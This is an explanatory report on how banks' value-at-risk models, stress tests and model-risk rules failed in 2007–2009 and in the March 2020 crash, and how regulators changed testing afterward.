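*How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, by the financial blogger Salmon, quotes UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders. For the largest group of its super senior positions, the bank bought protection against the first few percent of losses, typically 2 to 4 percent. Its analysis of "historical price movements" had indicated that this was enough, and the trading desk considered the positions fully hedged.

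On a $100 million position protected against the first 3 percent of losses, a 2 percent fall in price costs the bank nothing, but a 40 percent fall costs it $37 million. UBS's risk reports did not show this difference, because the bank treated such positions as neutral for VaR and its key reports showed only net positions, which left out those counted as hedged. Senior managers had no single overview of the bank's total investment in subprime mortgages. Most business lines also lacked a limit on the nominal amount they could hold, which would have applied regardless of VaR.

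A GARCH model for market prices would not have helped, because tripling a VaR contribution of zero still gives zero. GARCH applied to the bank's results could have reacted, but only after the first losses. A backtest, too, could reveal the problem only after losses. While prices barely moved, the positions earned a little interest each day and caused no exceptions. The exceptions came in the third quarter of 2007, when UBS already owned the $50 billion.

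### What could have found the missing risk

Any check that started from the bank's positions instead of its past results had a better chance of revealing the risk. UBS ran stress tests, which were its top executives' main tool for managing risk, but it based the shocks on historical statistics and had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press summary of the shareholder report, adds that both VaR and the stress tests relied on five years of "relatively positive growth". A stress test that uses only the shocks in such data misses the same risks as a backtest. UBS needed to ask what its CDOs would be worth if house prices fell, even if they had not fallen in the last five years.

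The bank's risk systems also held too little information about the underlying loans, including the year lenders made them, although default rates differed greatly between loans made in different years.

Some people inside UBS came close to finding the problem. Its internal auditors studied losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund business that UBS closed in May 2007, and told a risk committee how suddenly the lower layers of a CDO could erode. The committee asked whether the investment bank had similar positions, but did not get an answer until after the crisis had begun. UBS research analysts published warnings about subprime loans and gave investors a presentation titled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer.

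The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that no one could have foreseen the speed and practical effects of the crisis, and that nearly all other market participants had made the same errors as UBS. It also said its findings confirmed those of the Senior Supervisors Group, a body of bank supervisors that had reported on the losses in March 2008. But UBS lost far more than most of its competitors, so the common errors cannot be the whole explanation.

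The Commission's report describes two differences between UBS and its competitors that may help explain the gap. Some competitors began to cut back their securitization business and exposure to US housing in the third quarter of 2006, while UBS kept adding super senior positions until mid-2007. UBS also lent to its trading desks on easier terms than its competitors offered theirs. Super senior CDOs paid so little interest that they were worth holding only with cheap funding and in very large amounts. A higher internal interest rate would have discouraged the desk from buying them even if everyone at the bank had believed the VaR figures.

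Banks 2 and 4 in O'Brien and Szerszen's study may also have had risks missing from VaR. Slow adaptation alone should make a bank's VaR about as bad as a simple historical simulation of its trading results. This was roughly true of banks 1, 3 and 5, where average VaR in the crisis was between 86 and 114 percent of the simple model's, but the figure was 42 percent at bank 2 and 61 percent at bank 4. The simple model did not use position data, but its data included every loss the bank had suffered, whatever the source. A longer window or older market data could also explain part of the gap, and the study does not identify the cause. Any bank could have made the same comparison each day from its own records. If VaR stays far below a figure based on the bank's recent losses, the bank should check for positions that its VaR model does not cover.

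## What banks and regulators changed in testing, 2009 to 2019

The VaR models of 2007 reacted too slowly to rising volatility, and at UBS they left out the positions that lost the most. Regulators spent the next decade writing new tests to catch these faults. They also made large banks estimate how much they would lose in a severe recession and told them how to review their models. The newest market-risk tests were still not in force in the US, the EU or the UK in early December 2026.

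### Stressed VaR

In July 2009, the Basel Committee added a second VaR to the capital formula. To calculate this stressed VaR, a bank applies the market moves of a past crisis to its current positions. It has to use a continuous 12-month period that would have been bad for its own portfolio, which in practice has almost always meant a period around 2008. Apart from some separate charges, the bank then holds

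capital = max(VaR, m × average VaR) + max(stressed VaR, m × average stressed VaR)

where each average covers 60 days and m is at least three.

A bank whose ten-day VaR averages $30 million needed $90 million of capital under the old formula. The new formula adds a second term, based on the VaR of the same positions under the conditions of 2008. If that VaR is $80 million, the second term is $240 million and the total is $330 million. When volatility triples, the first term eventually rises to $270 million but the second does not change, so the total rises by 55 percent, compared with 200 percent under the old formula. The bank already holds much of the capital before the crisis, when it is easier to raise.

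Banks cannot backtest stressed VaR by counting exceptions, because it does not forecast the next day's loss. Supervisors went on counting exceptions against the ordinary VaR, which was as slow to adjust as before, so the new charge could not prevent the exceptions of March 2020. Stressed VaR also could not reveal risks that a bank's model left out. If a bank treats a position as neutral for VaR, the position stays neutral whichever year's data the bank uses. The 2009 rules dealt more bluntly with products like UBS's CDOs, taking most securitized products out of banks' own models and setting fixed charges for them.

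### Expected shortfall

The size of the losses beyond VaR has no effect on VaR itself. In January 2016, the Basel Committee published new market-risk rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which it revised in 2019. They replace both VaRs with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days. If VaR(q) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with probability q, then

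expected shortfall = (1 / 0.025) × ∫ VaR(q) dq, for q from 0 to 0.025

Over 400 days, the worst 2.5 percent are ten days. These are the ten worst losses of two invented portfolios, in millions of dollars:

| Portfolio | Ten worst losses | 1% VaR (fourth-worst loss) | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 20, 29 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 20, 229 | 15 | 35 |

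VaR is the same for both, but B's expected shortfall is more than double the other's because of its one disastrous day. For normally distributed returns, the change hardly matters, since expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and the 1 percent VaR is 2.33. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is about 11 percent higher than VaR.

The day before its disaster, though, portfolio B may have looked just like A. The estimate of expected shortfall that O'Brien and Szerszen tested was likewise too low in the crisis. The FRTB therefore requires banks to calculate expected shortfall on a period of stress, which they must look for in data going back at least to 2007. Many of the prices and rates that a bank tracks today have no such history, so it makes the calculation with those that do and scales up the result:

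expected shortfall = (reduced set, stress period) × (full set, today) / (reduced set, today)

Suppose the reduced set gives $60 million in the stress period and $20 million today, and the full set gives $25 million today. The bank uses $60 million × 25/20 = $75 million. This assumes that the newer risks add a quarter to the total in a crisis, as they do in ordinary markets, but a crisis can easily change that ratio.

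Expected shortfall is harder to backtest than VaR. Only about six trading days a year fall in the worst 2.5 percent, too few to check an average loss reliably. The Basel Committee therefore kept VaR for backtesting, even though banks will use expected shortfall to set capital.

### Tests for each trading desk

The original Basel test counts exceptions for the bank as a whole, so one desk's error can hide another's. Suppose the interest-rate desk reports a VaR of $10 million that should be $20 million, and the currency desk reports $30 million that should be $20 million. If the two risks are independent and normally distributed, the bank reports √(10² + 30²) = $31.6 million, a little above the correct $28.3 million, and passes. If the interest-rate desk then triples its positions, the reported VaR rises to $42.4 million, but the correct figure rises to $63.2 million.

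Under the FRTB, each desk has to pass its own backtest. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions to its 1 percent VaR in a year, or more than 30 to its 2.5 percent VaR, the bank must use the regulators' standard formula for that desk. The limits are lenient. If exceptions are independent from day to day, a desk whose true exception rate for the 1 percent VaR is 3 percent has more than 12 exceptions in only about 4 percent of years, and a desk whose true rate is 5 percent has more than 12 in about half of years.

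The other new test, profit-and-loss attribution, can reveal a fault even when there have been no large losses. Each day the bank calculates two profit-and-loss figures for the positions the desk held the previous evening, one from the full pricing models it uses for its accounts and one from the simplified model behind its risk figures. If the risk model represents every corporate bond by a single index, and one bond falls while the index doesn't move, the first figure might be a loss of $2 million and the second zero.

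The test compares about 250 such pairs in two ways. The rank correlation shows whether the good and bad days coincide. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of results, on a scale from 0 to 1. A desk passes with a correlation of at least 0.80 and a gap of at most 0.09. It loses permission to use its model if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. Any other result leads to a surcharge.

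A desk that held only positions like UBS's hedged CDOs, which the risk model treated as neutral, would probably fail this test as soon as the recorded prices of those positions began to move. But both results that the test compares come from the bank's own models. If the pricing model and the risk model are both built on the mistaken assumption that AAA securities are safe, their results will agree even though both are wrong.

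### When the new market-risk rules take effect

US regulators first proposed their version in July 2023 and published a new one in March 2026, according to the derivatives trade association ISDA (2026). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) points out that the new text lacked a deadline, which makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work. *Bowman* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed should finalize the rules that month. Until new rules take effect, large US trading banks remain under the older system of VaR and stressed VaR.

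The EU has applied most of the wider Basel III reforms since January 2025 but has postponed the market-risk part several times, most recently to 1 January 2027. According to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026), the European Commission adopted further amendments on 4 June 2026. They take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the member states object. In March, Mondo Visione's *EU To Delay FRTB Regulation Amid 'Concerns' Over EU Bank Competitiveness* (2026) described a plan under which banks would run the new calculations, but a multiplier would cancel the resulting increase in capital for up to three years.

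The UK plans to start most of its Basel package in January 2027, according to ActiveViam's *The Basel endgame* (2026). But its regulator has delayed the new rules for banks' internal market-risk models until 1 January 2028 because other major jurisdictions had not confirmed their start dates (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

### Stress tests on a chosen scenario

In a supervisory stress test, officials choose a scenario, such as a deep recession, and estimate how much capital each bank would have left. In early 2009, US regulators tested 19 large banking groups this way. They estimated losses of about $600 billion over two years in the worse of two scenarios and told ten of the groups to raise about $75 billion in total. Congress made yearly tests mandatory in 2010.

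A stress test's result depends first on how severe the scenario is. In the worse scenario of 2009, regulators assumed that unemployment would average 8.9 percent that year, and it averaged 9.3 percent. House prices fell much less than the 22 percent they had assumed. A scenario is not a forecast, as the Fed emphasized again for its 2026 test, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Checking afterward whether a scenario came true therefore reveals little about whether it was a good choice.

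The timing of losses matters too, so the Fed judges banks by the lowest level their capital reaches. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital, earns $1 billion a quarter before losses, and loses $12 billion over nine quarters. It ends with $9 billion whatever the timing. If the losses arrive evenly, its capital never falls below $9 billion. If they all arrive in the first three quarters, it falls to $3 billion, which may be too little for other banks to keep lending to it.

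Officials also have to assume how the variables in a scenario move together. In the Fed's scenario for 2022, unemployment rose to 10 percent, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. Unemployment actually stayed low that year, and the Fed raised its interest rate by more than four percentage points. Silicon Valley Bank, whose long-term bonds lost much of their value as rates rose, failed in March 2023. The bank was not yet due for the Fed's test, but the 2022 scenario would not have revealed its main problem, because falling rates make such bonds more valuable.

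Stress tests feed the scenario into loss models, which analysts fit to past data. Even if the scenario corrects an overly mild forecast of house prices, the loss model can still have the wrong relation between prices and defaults. Kiefer and Mayock's 2006 model predicted too few defaults even when given the actual path of the economy. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had used both an overly mild path for house prices and a wrong relation between prices and defaults.

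### Whether banks should see the test in advance

Since 2020, the Fed has used the stress test to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. A bank must hold more capital if its capital ratio falls further in the test scenario. Banks therefore wanted to know how the Fed's models worked, and industry groups sued over the models' secrecy in December 2024. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to open the models and scenarios to public comment.

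Under the timetable that Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describe, the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October but test the positions that banks held on 30 September, so a bank could not change the tested positions after reading that year's scenario. But it could still study the published models and buy more of the assets they treat leniently.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who voted against the changes, expects this kind of gaming. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that the test could become "an ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort". In February 2026, the Fed kept stress-test capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this an example of the stagnation that public comment would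 cause.

*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, describes the changes the Fed adopted on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. From 2028, a bank's capital requirement will depend on the average of its last two stress test results. The Fed expects the changes together to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count. Two banking associations argued that openness makes the test more accurate and lets banks plan their capital more carefully.

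Outside experts can find mistakes more easily in a published model than in a secret one. But averaging results, like using a long VaR window, delays the response to new risk. If a bank's result jumps from 3 to 5 percent because it has taken more risk, its requirement at first rises only to 4 percent. Barr proposed separating the stress test from capital requirements, according to Banking Dive. Banks would then have less reason to game the test, though a bad result would also have weaker consequences for them.

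### Review by people who did not build the model

In April 2011, the Fed and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management, known by its Fed number, SR 11-7. It applied to all models, including credit scores and VaR, and made backtesting only one part of validation. Banks were also supposed to check that a model's design and assumptions made sense, and to monitor the model while it was in use. For models with long forecast horizons, they were to look for early signs of error instead of waiting for final outcomes. For example, a mortgage lender following this advice in 2006 would have looked for early signs of error in its forecasts for 2005 loans instead of waiting 24 months to check them.

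SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the skill to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. Influence matters, as UBS showed when its risk committee could not get the question about CDOs answered in time.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The new guidance keeps SR 11-7's review of a model's design, comparison with outcomes, continuing monitoring and effective challenge. It lists out-of-time tests as an option for developers and adds that serious risk can remain even after rigorous validation. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for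 Banks* (2026).

The 2026 version is looser than SR 11-7, which called for banks to review each model at least once a year. Banks now decide the timing themselves. The 2026 version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

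The guidance covers AI models, including machine-learning credit scores. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to choose suitable controls for these themselves. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI models.

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "super intelligence", as a recent executive order does. The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a system could do, regardless of its technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. It also suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according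 to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks.

### Preparing for the last crisis

Critics often say that each of these changes adds the last crisis to the data but leaves banks exposed to a different one. This is largely true of stressed VaR and expected shortfall. A bank holding mostly long-term government bonds could search the data from every year between 2007 and 2019 without finding a rise in interest rates like that of 2022. The criticism applies less to the desk-level tests, which would detect an incomplete risk model in any kind of market.

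Defenders of the new system can reply that scenarios and independent challenge do not depend on past data alone. In 2005, the investment bank estimated subprime losses under falling house prices without needing loan records from a national fall. A reviewer could also have read a default model's weights and found the wrong sign on down payments.

The reply is right about what these methods can do, but people still have to use them well. The same investment bank thought its worst scenario was unlikely, UBS rejected harsher assumptions, and the Fed's 2022 scenario followed the pattern of earlier recessions. Independent reviewers have mostly lived through the same history as the developers, so they are more likely to notice a faulty assumption in a model than to imagine a crisis unlike any they have seen.

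## Bank value-at-risk models from March 2020

US banks' losses exceeded their VaR forecasts 207 times in the first quarter of 2020, according to the Risk.net article *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. The rules applied to 32 banks, so correct models would have produced about 20 exceptions in the quarter's 62 trading days. The number jumped in early March, when the coronavirus pandemic caused a crash in stock and bond markets. Regulators mostly attributed the exceptions to the markets and waived the penalties, but evidence from individual trading desks suggests that slow models also contributed.

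### Fifty-seven exceptions at nine banks

Federal Reserve staff asked banks for confidential data on each exception, and nine systemically important banks and 16 others responded. Abboud and colleagues studied the nine in detail and found 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 per bank. A correct model would have averaged 0.6. *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1* gives figures for named banks in a slightly different group. Wells Fargo had eight exceptions, JP Morgan and Bank of America had seven each, and BNY Mellon had none. On some days, losses were more than four times VaR.

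In the pandemic crash, the banks lost more on bonds and interest rates than on stocks. Credit trading contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions, interest-rate trading to 32 and stock trading to 20. More than one business could contribute to the same exception. The nine banks lost $6.3 billion on the days with exceptions, an average of $110 million per exception.

These hypothetical losses assume that each bank kept the previous evening's positions all day. The largest banks' actual trading results for the period were positive because they earned more on new trades than they lost on old positions. *Impact of the Volcker Rule on the Trading Revenue* (Modig, Inanoglu and Lynch, 2024) studied the 21 largest US trading firms over 100 days around the crash and found that profits were consistent with fees and commissions on heavy trading and with wider gaps between buying and selling prices.

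If US rules had still counted actual results, many of the exceptions would have disappeared, but VaR would have been just as wrong about the positions it covers. Banks cannot rely on such income in every crisis. Abboud and colleagues point out that in 2007 to 2009 trading volume fell sharply and banks suffered large trading losses.

### Market moves compared with 2008

Most market prices and rates moved further in a single day in March 2020 than on a very bad day in 2007 to 2009. The last column below shows the shocks in the severe scenario that the Fed published on 6 February 2020 for its stress test, before the pandemic affected markets.

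| Market measure | Worst day, early 2020 | 1-in-100 day, 2007–2009 | Largest total move, early 2020 | Fed scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 stock index | −12% | −6% | −34% | −26% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield (percentage points) | −0.21 | −0.17 | −1.34 | −0.60 |
| VIX (points) | +24.9 | +7.0 | +70.6 | +49.4 |
| Cost of default insurance on sound companies | +33% | +10% | +247% | +433% |
| Extra yield on top-rated municipal bonds (percentage points) | +0.52 | +0.14 | +2.15 | +0.28 |
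| Gold price | −3.6% | −3.9% | −12.5% | +11.2% |

Gold was one of only three measures in the study with a milder worst day in 2020. Gold often rises in a crisis, and the Fed's scenario assumed it would, but it fell. So even a test based on a chosen scenario would have been too mild for some portfolios, and for others it would have shown a gain instead of a loss, or the reverse.

The comparison with 2008 exaggerates the difference, because it sets the worst day of 2020 against a 1-in-100 day from the earlier period. Three years contain about 750 trading days, so a 1-in-100 day is roughly the eighth-worst. The S&P 500's worst day in 2008 was a fall of 9 percent, closer to the 12 percent fall in 2020. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by more than 0.4 percentage points on one day in March 2009, about twice its largest daily fall in 2020. The table shows that a 1 percent VaR based on data from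 2007 to 2009 would have been too low for the worst days of 2020 in most markets, but not that those days were worse than anything banks had seen before.

### How simpler models would have done

Abboud and colleagues also tested whether other models would have performed better. They calculated VaR for a stock index, a Treasury bond index, a corporate bond index and an equal mix of the three. The table shows the number of exceptions in the first quarter of 2020.

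| Model | Stocks | Treasuries | Corporate bonds | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, current data, weights updated daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, current data, weights from 2019 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GARCH, data a week old, weights from 2019 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Historical simulation, current data | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week old | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The best GARCH model had fewer exceptions than historical simulation in every column, but the worst had more on the equal mix because it used old data and old weights. A fast-reacting model loses much of its advantage if the bank takes a week to load market prices into it. Banks can fix this delay without predicting anything, and testers can find it in quiet markets by checking the dates on the data.

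In four of the five rows, the equal mix had more exceptions than any of its parts. A likely reason is that Treasury prices usually rise when stocks fall, so a model fitted to earlier data treats a mix of the two as safer than either alone. In mid-March 2020, investors sold both to raise cash, and for several days the Treasuries added to the losses.

### A changed reaction to shocks

In a GARCH model, volatility changes from day to day, but the weights on the latest squared surprise and the latest variance stay fixed. Abboud and colleagues estimated these weights twice, each time from 261 trading days. The weight on the latest squared surprise was 0.29 with data up to 6 March and 0.39 with data up to the end of 27 March.

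Suppose the variance is 1 and the portfolio then loses five standard deviations, a squared surprise of 25. Leaving out the small constant, the two sets of weights give these variances for the next day:

early March: 0.286 × 25 + 0.587 × 1 = 7.7

late March: 0.394 × 25 + 0.602 × 1 = 10.5

VaR is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the earlier weights make it about 14 percent lower. They also make VaR fall back sooner, because the sum of the two weights determines how long a rise in volatility lasts. At the earlier sum of 0.87, half of any increase in variance fades within about five trading days, while at the later sum of 0.996 this takes about eight months.

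In these estimates, the regime change affected both the level of volatility and how volatility responds to shocks. An adaptive model adjusts to a new level automatically, but it can adjust to a new response only if someone re-estimates the weights after the new pattern has appeared in the data. On the equal mix, the model with 2019 weights had nine exceptions, and the one with daily updates had six.

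The evidence for a change in the weights is fairly weak. Their standard errors are 0.07 and 0.11, so the rise of 0.11 could be chance. The two samples also share all but about 15 days, so a few extreme days in March caused the whole difference. Even the best model, which updated its weights every day, had ten times as many exceptions as it should have. Most of its failures must have had another cause, such as large losses that came before volatility had risen.

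### Were the markets or the models at fault?

Abboud and colleagues conclude that market conditions were the main cause of the exceptions and that the banks' models had no material deficiencies. They reason that the banks averaged 6.3 exceptions on very complicated portfolios, while the best simple model had six on a mix of three indices. It seems unfair to blame the banks if the best available method did no better.

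This shows that the banks' models were about as good as the alternatives, but they could still have been inadequate, because a bank needs enough capital to cover its losses even if its competitors would have made the same mistake. If exceptions are independent from day to day, a correct 1 percent VaR model has six or more in only about one out of every 26,000 quarters. The best GARCH model also failed by that standard.

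The comparison may also make the banks' models look better than they were, as the study partly acknowledges. Banks have tended to set VaR too high in calm periods, and a bank that starts with a high VaR has fewer exceptions when volatility rises, even if its model reacts no faster. Suppose volatility triples and VaR does not change. A VaR that was twice the correct figure is now two thirds of it, while one that was accurate is now one third. A fairer test would apply GARCH to each bank's own trading results, as O'Brien and Szerszen did for 2007 to 2009.

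Data on individual trading desks give more direct evidence against the models. In *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, Anderson and Mawhirter (2023) tested whether information that banks already had could predict exceptions, which it should not do if a model is correct. They found that exceptions in the past ten business days predicted further ones, more strongly in the crisis than in 2019. The level of the VIX also predicted exceptions, and both results held across asset classes. Anderson also co-wrote the Fed study.

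The VIX is public and updates throughout the day, so a bank could have used it to raise VaR before the next loss. The standard day-to-day clustering test could have missed some of the ten-day pattern. In an earlier version of the work, circulated in 2020, Anderson and Mawhirter found that the desks' models were slow to reflect new information during the crash. Abboud and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that old data may have been a problem.

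Anderson and Mawhirter found no single market factor that was associated with the exceptions on the day they happened. This fits the Fed study's finding that losses came from many markets, so a single missing risk, like UBS's CDOs in 2007, is unlikely to explain the whole episode.

The two studies are compatible. Markets moved so violently that every model in the comparison failed, and the banks' models also reacted more slowly than they could have. On the equal mix, switching from historical simulation to the best GARCH model removed three of nine exceptions. This suggests that a faster model could have prevented about a third of exceptions, though the result comes from one hypothetical portfolio in one quarter. A model that also used the VIX might have prevented some of the other six. But a bank could not have avoided an exception on the first very bad day after a calm period unless its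 VaR had been far too high beforehand.

### Relief from the penalty

Without relief, the exceptions would have raised US banks' multipliers and added about $3.3 billion to their capital requirements for market risk. The relief made the total 9 percent lower than otherwise. US regulators first let banks use their end-2019 multipliers until 30 September 2020. After examining the banks' data, they excluded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March. They still counted exceptions outside that window, which mostly came from month-end changes in valuations or from risks specific to one bank.

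On 30 March 2020, the UK regulator let banks offset the effect of new exceptions by reducing their capital charge for risks that VaR leaves out, according to the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020). This kept total capital steady but cut the protection against those risks just as VaR was proving too low.

In the euro area, the multiplier has one part that depends on the number of exceptions and another that supervisors set to allow for other weaknesses in a bank's model. On 16 April, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2020) temporarily lowered the second part to compensate for the rise in the first, and promised a review after six months. In June, the EU added a temporary rule to its capital law. *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (Better Regulation, 2020) let supervisors, in individual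 cases, exclude exceptions that occurred in 2020 and 2021 if they did not result from deficiencies in the model.

The EU rule left supervisors to judge each bank's model, while the US window applied regardless of model quality. A fixed window is quicker to apply and harder for banks to dispute. But a desk with old data received the same relief as one with an excellent model, so neither bank had a new financial reason to improve.

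### Penalizing a model in a crisis

The multiplier is most likely to go up in a crisis, when extra capital is hardest to raise. A bank that cannot raise it may sell securities or lend less, which makes the crisis worse. Economists call a requirement that tightens in bad times procyclical.

In the earlier stressed VaR example, the bank's requirement rises from $330 million to $510 million when its VaR triples, even with no penalty. Ten exceptions raise the multiplier to 4 and the requirement to $680 million. The 2020 relief removed only this second increase. According to *The long-term effect of Covid-19 on market risk capital*, JP Morgan's capital charge based on ordinary VaR rose by 377 percent in the first half of 2020, and its charge based on stressed VaR rose by 39 percent.

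Li, Petrasek and Tian (2025), in *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, found that US dealers in Treasury securities cut their positions as they get closer to their desks' internal VaR limits. This makes the regulators' worry plausible, but banks set these limits themselves, so the result does not show how much a higher multiplier would have reduced trading.

The penalty is also a badly timed incentive. Exceptions count for 250 trading days, so a bank that repaired its model in April 2020 would have kept its March exceptions until spring 2021. But if banks expect regulators to excuse exceptions in every crisis, the penalty will rarely apply when models fail most seriously, and will fall mainly on banks that have a bad year when others do not.

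Regulators could reduce the conflict by waiving the higher capital multiplier during a crisis but requiring each bank to show that its data were current and that its model did at least as well as a simple GARCH model on the bank's own results. The Basel Committee's 1996 framework already let supervisors respond to a major market shift by requiring the bank to update its model quickly.

Under the FRTB, requirements should rise less when a crisis begins, because they always reflect a period of stress. But exceptions can raise the FRTB's multiplier from 1.5 to 2, the same one-third increase as under the old rules. Supervisors can waive that increase and can let a trading desk keep using a model that has failed a backtest.

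The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/789* (2025) sets out when such a waiver is possible in the EU. The European Banking Authority must find severe stress across borders or a "major regime shift" that makes the backtest a poor guide to the model's quality. It must consider how fast the change came, whether correlations shifted, and whether volatility was comparable to that of 2008 or 2020. A rise in volatility may not be enough by itself.

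One criterion is how far market statistics in the crisis differ from those in the data behind the bank's VaR. A large difference is a reasonable sign of a regime change, but it can also be a sign that the model adapts slowly, because the difference tends to grow with the length and age of the bank's data window. The Authority therefore needs evidence of how a faster-adapting model would have performed before it can judge whether the bank was unlucky or careless.

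### Exceptions since 2021

Exceptions nearly stopped after the crash. The table combines figures from two Risk.net articles, *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* and *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*.

| Period | Exceptions per quarter, all US banks |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 207 |
| Second quarter of 2020 to third quarter of 2021 | 7 or fewer |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 to first quarter of 2023 | 10 to 30 |
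| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 15 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 34 |

About 34 banks use such models, so correct ones would produce roughly 21 exceptions a quarter. The quiet quarters of 2020 and 2021 had at most a third of that number, so VaR was too high, as it had been before 2007. The March 2020 crash was probably one reason, because in historical simulation its losses kept VaR high for as long as they stayed in the data window, which was at least a year at most banks. Exceptions became common again in late 2021, about when those losses would have left a window of 12 to 18 months. Markets also became more volatile then, so the timing alone does not prove the cause.

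Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought more exceptions, especially for European banks with large positions in Russian derivatives. FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* reports that risk managers thought it unfair for banks to face higher capital requirements because of the war. Regulators had accepted the same argument in 2020.

The next large shock came on 2 April 2025, when President Trump announced new US tariffs. The 34 exceptions that quarter were the most since the pandemic, but only about 60 percent more than expected from correct models. Barclays had five, and its model lost its green rating for the first time since 2018, according to *Barclays logs five VAR breaches amid tariff turmoil*. BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two each in April, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*.

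This time the penalty applied at JP Morgan, where two exceptions in the quarter brought the total to six in nine months and raised the multiplier to 3.5. *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs* reports that this added $4.1 billion to the bank's market risk-weighted assets, the figure to which regulators apply capital ratios. At the basic ratio of 8 percent, the increase requires about $330 million of capital. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that the bank's trading revenue averaged $139 million a day that quarter, so the extra capital equaled less than three days' revenue. A requirement that small is unlikely to force a large bank to sell assets, but it also gives the bank little reason to rebuild its model.

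The 2020 comparison had shown how much a one-week delay could matter, and slow data was still a problem after the tariff announcement. Some banks had the most difficulty getting timely and complete data, according to Energy Risk's *Tariff turmoil tests limits of market risk playbooks*.

Exceptions rose again in 2026. Walker (2026) reports in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* that several of the largest US banks had exceptions in the first quarter, including three at Goldman Sachs, whose capital multiplier rose above three for the first time in more than a decade. Three exceptions are too few to raise the multiplier, so Goldman must have had at least two others in the previous nine months or so. Buttle (2026) reports in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* that the number of exceptions at US banks more than doubled in the third quarter, and that Goldman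 and Bank of America received higher multipliers.

A few higher multipliers are weak evidence of bad models. A correct model has five or more exceptions, enough to leave the green zone, in about 11 percent of years, so among 34 banks with correct models, three or four would be outside the zone at any time. Exceptions at many banks within the same few weeks would be stronger evidence, especially if a bank's recent exceptions still predict its next ones.

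## Credit scores and loss forecasts in the pandemic, from 2020

Models of consumer loans predicted far too many defaults in 2020, whereas mortgage models had predicted too few in 2007. US unemployment jumped from 4.4 percent in March 2020 to 14.7 percent in April, and models fitted to earlier recessions therefore forecast heavy losses. In May, McKinsey published one such forecast, *COVID-19 crisis could almost triple US credit-card losses* (2020). Instead, charge-offs, the loans that lenders write off as lost, fell below what were already record lows. Becnel (2021), in *Credit Card Delinquencies Decline and Defaults Remain Resistant to the Pandemic*, notes that late payments on cards also fell in 2020, unlike in past recessions.

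The main cause was government support on a larger scale than in any earlier data. Part of that support changed how lenders recorded missed payments, which made the data for later tests less reliable. In 2021 and 2022, lenders approved loans based on credit scores that had risen during the pandemic, and many of those loans went bad quickly.

### Reserves that depend on a forecast

Banks set aside reserves for loans they do not expect to collect. For about 40 years, US banks reserved only for losses that were already probable. After 2009, critics said this rule had delayed reserves until the crisis was under way. In 2016, the body that sets US accounting standards replaced it with current expected credit loss (CECL), which requires a bank to reserve for a loan's expected lifetime losses as soon as it makes the loan. The bank uses economic forecasts as far ahead as it can justify them, and long-run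 averages after that. Most listed banks had to switch at the start of 2020, and the rest by January 2023.

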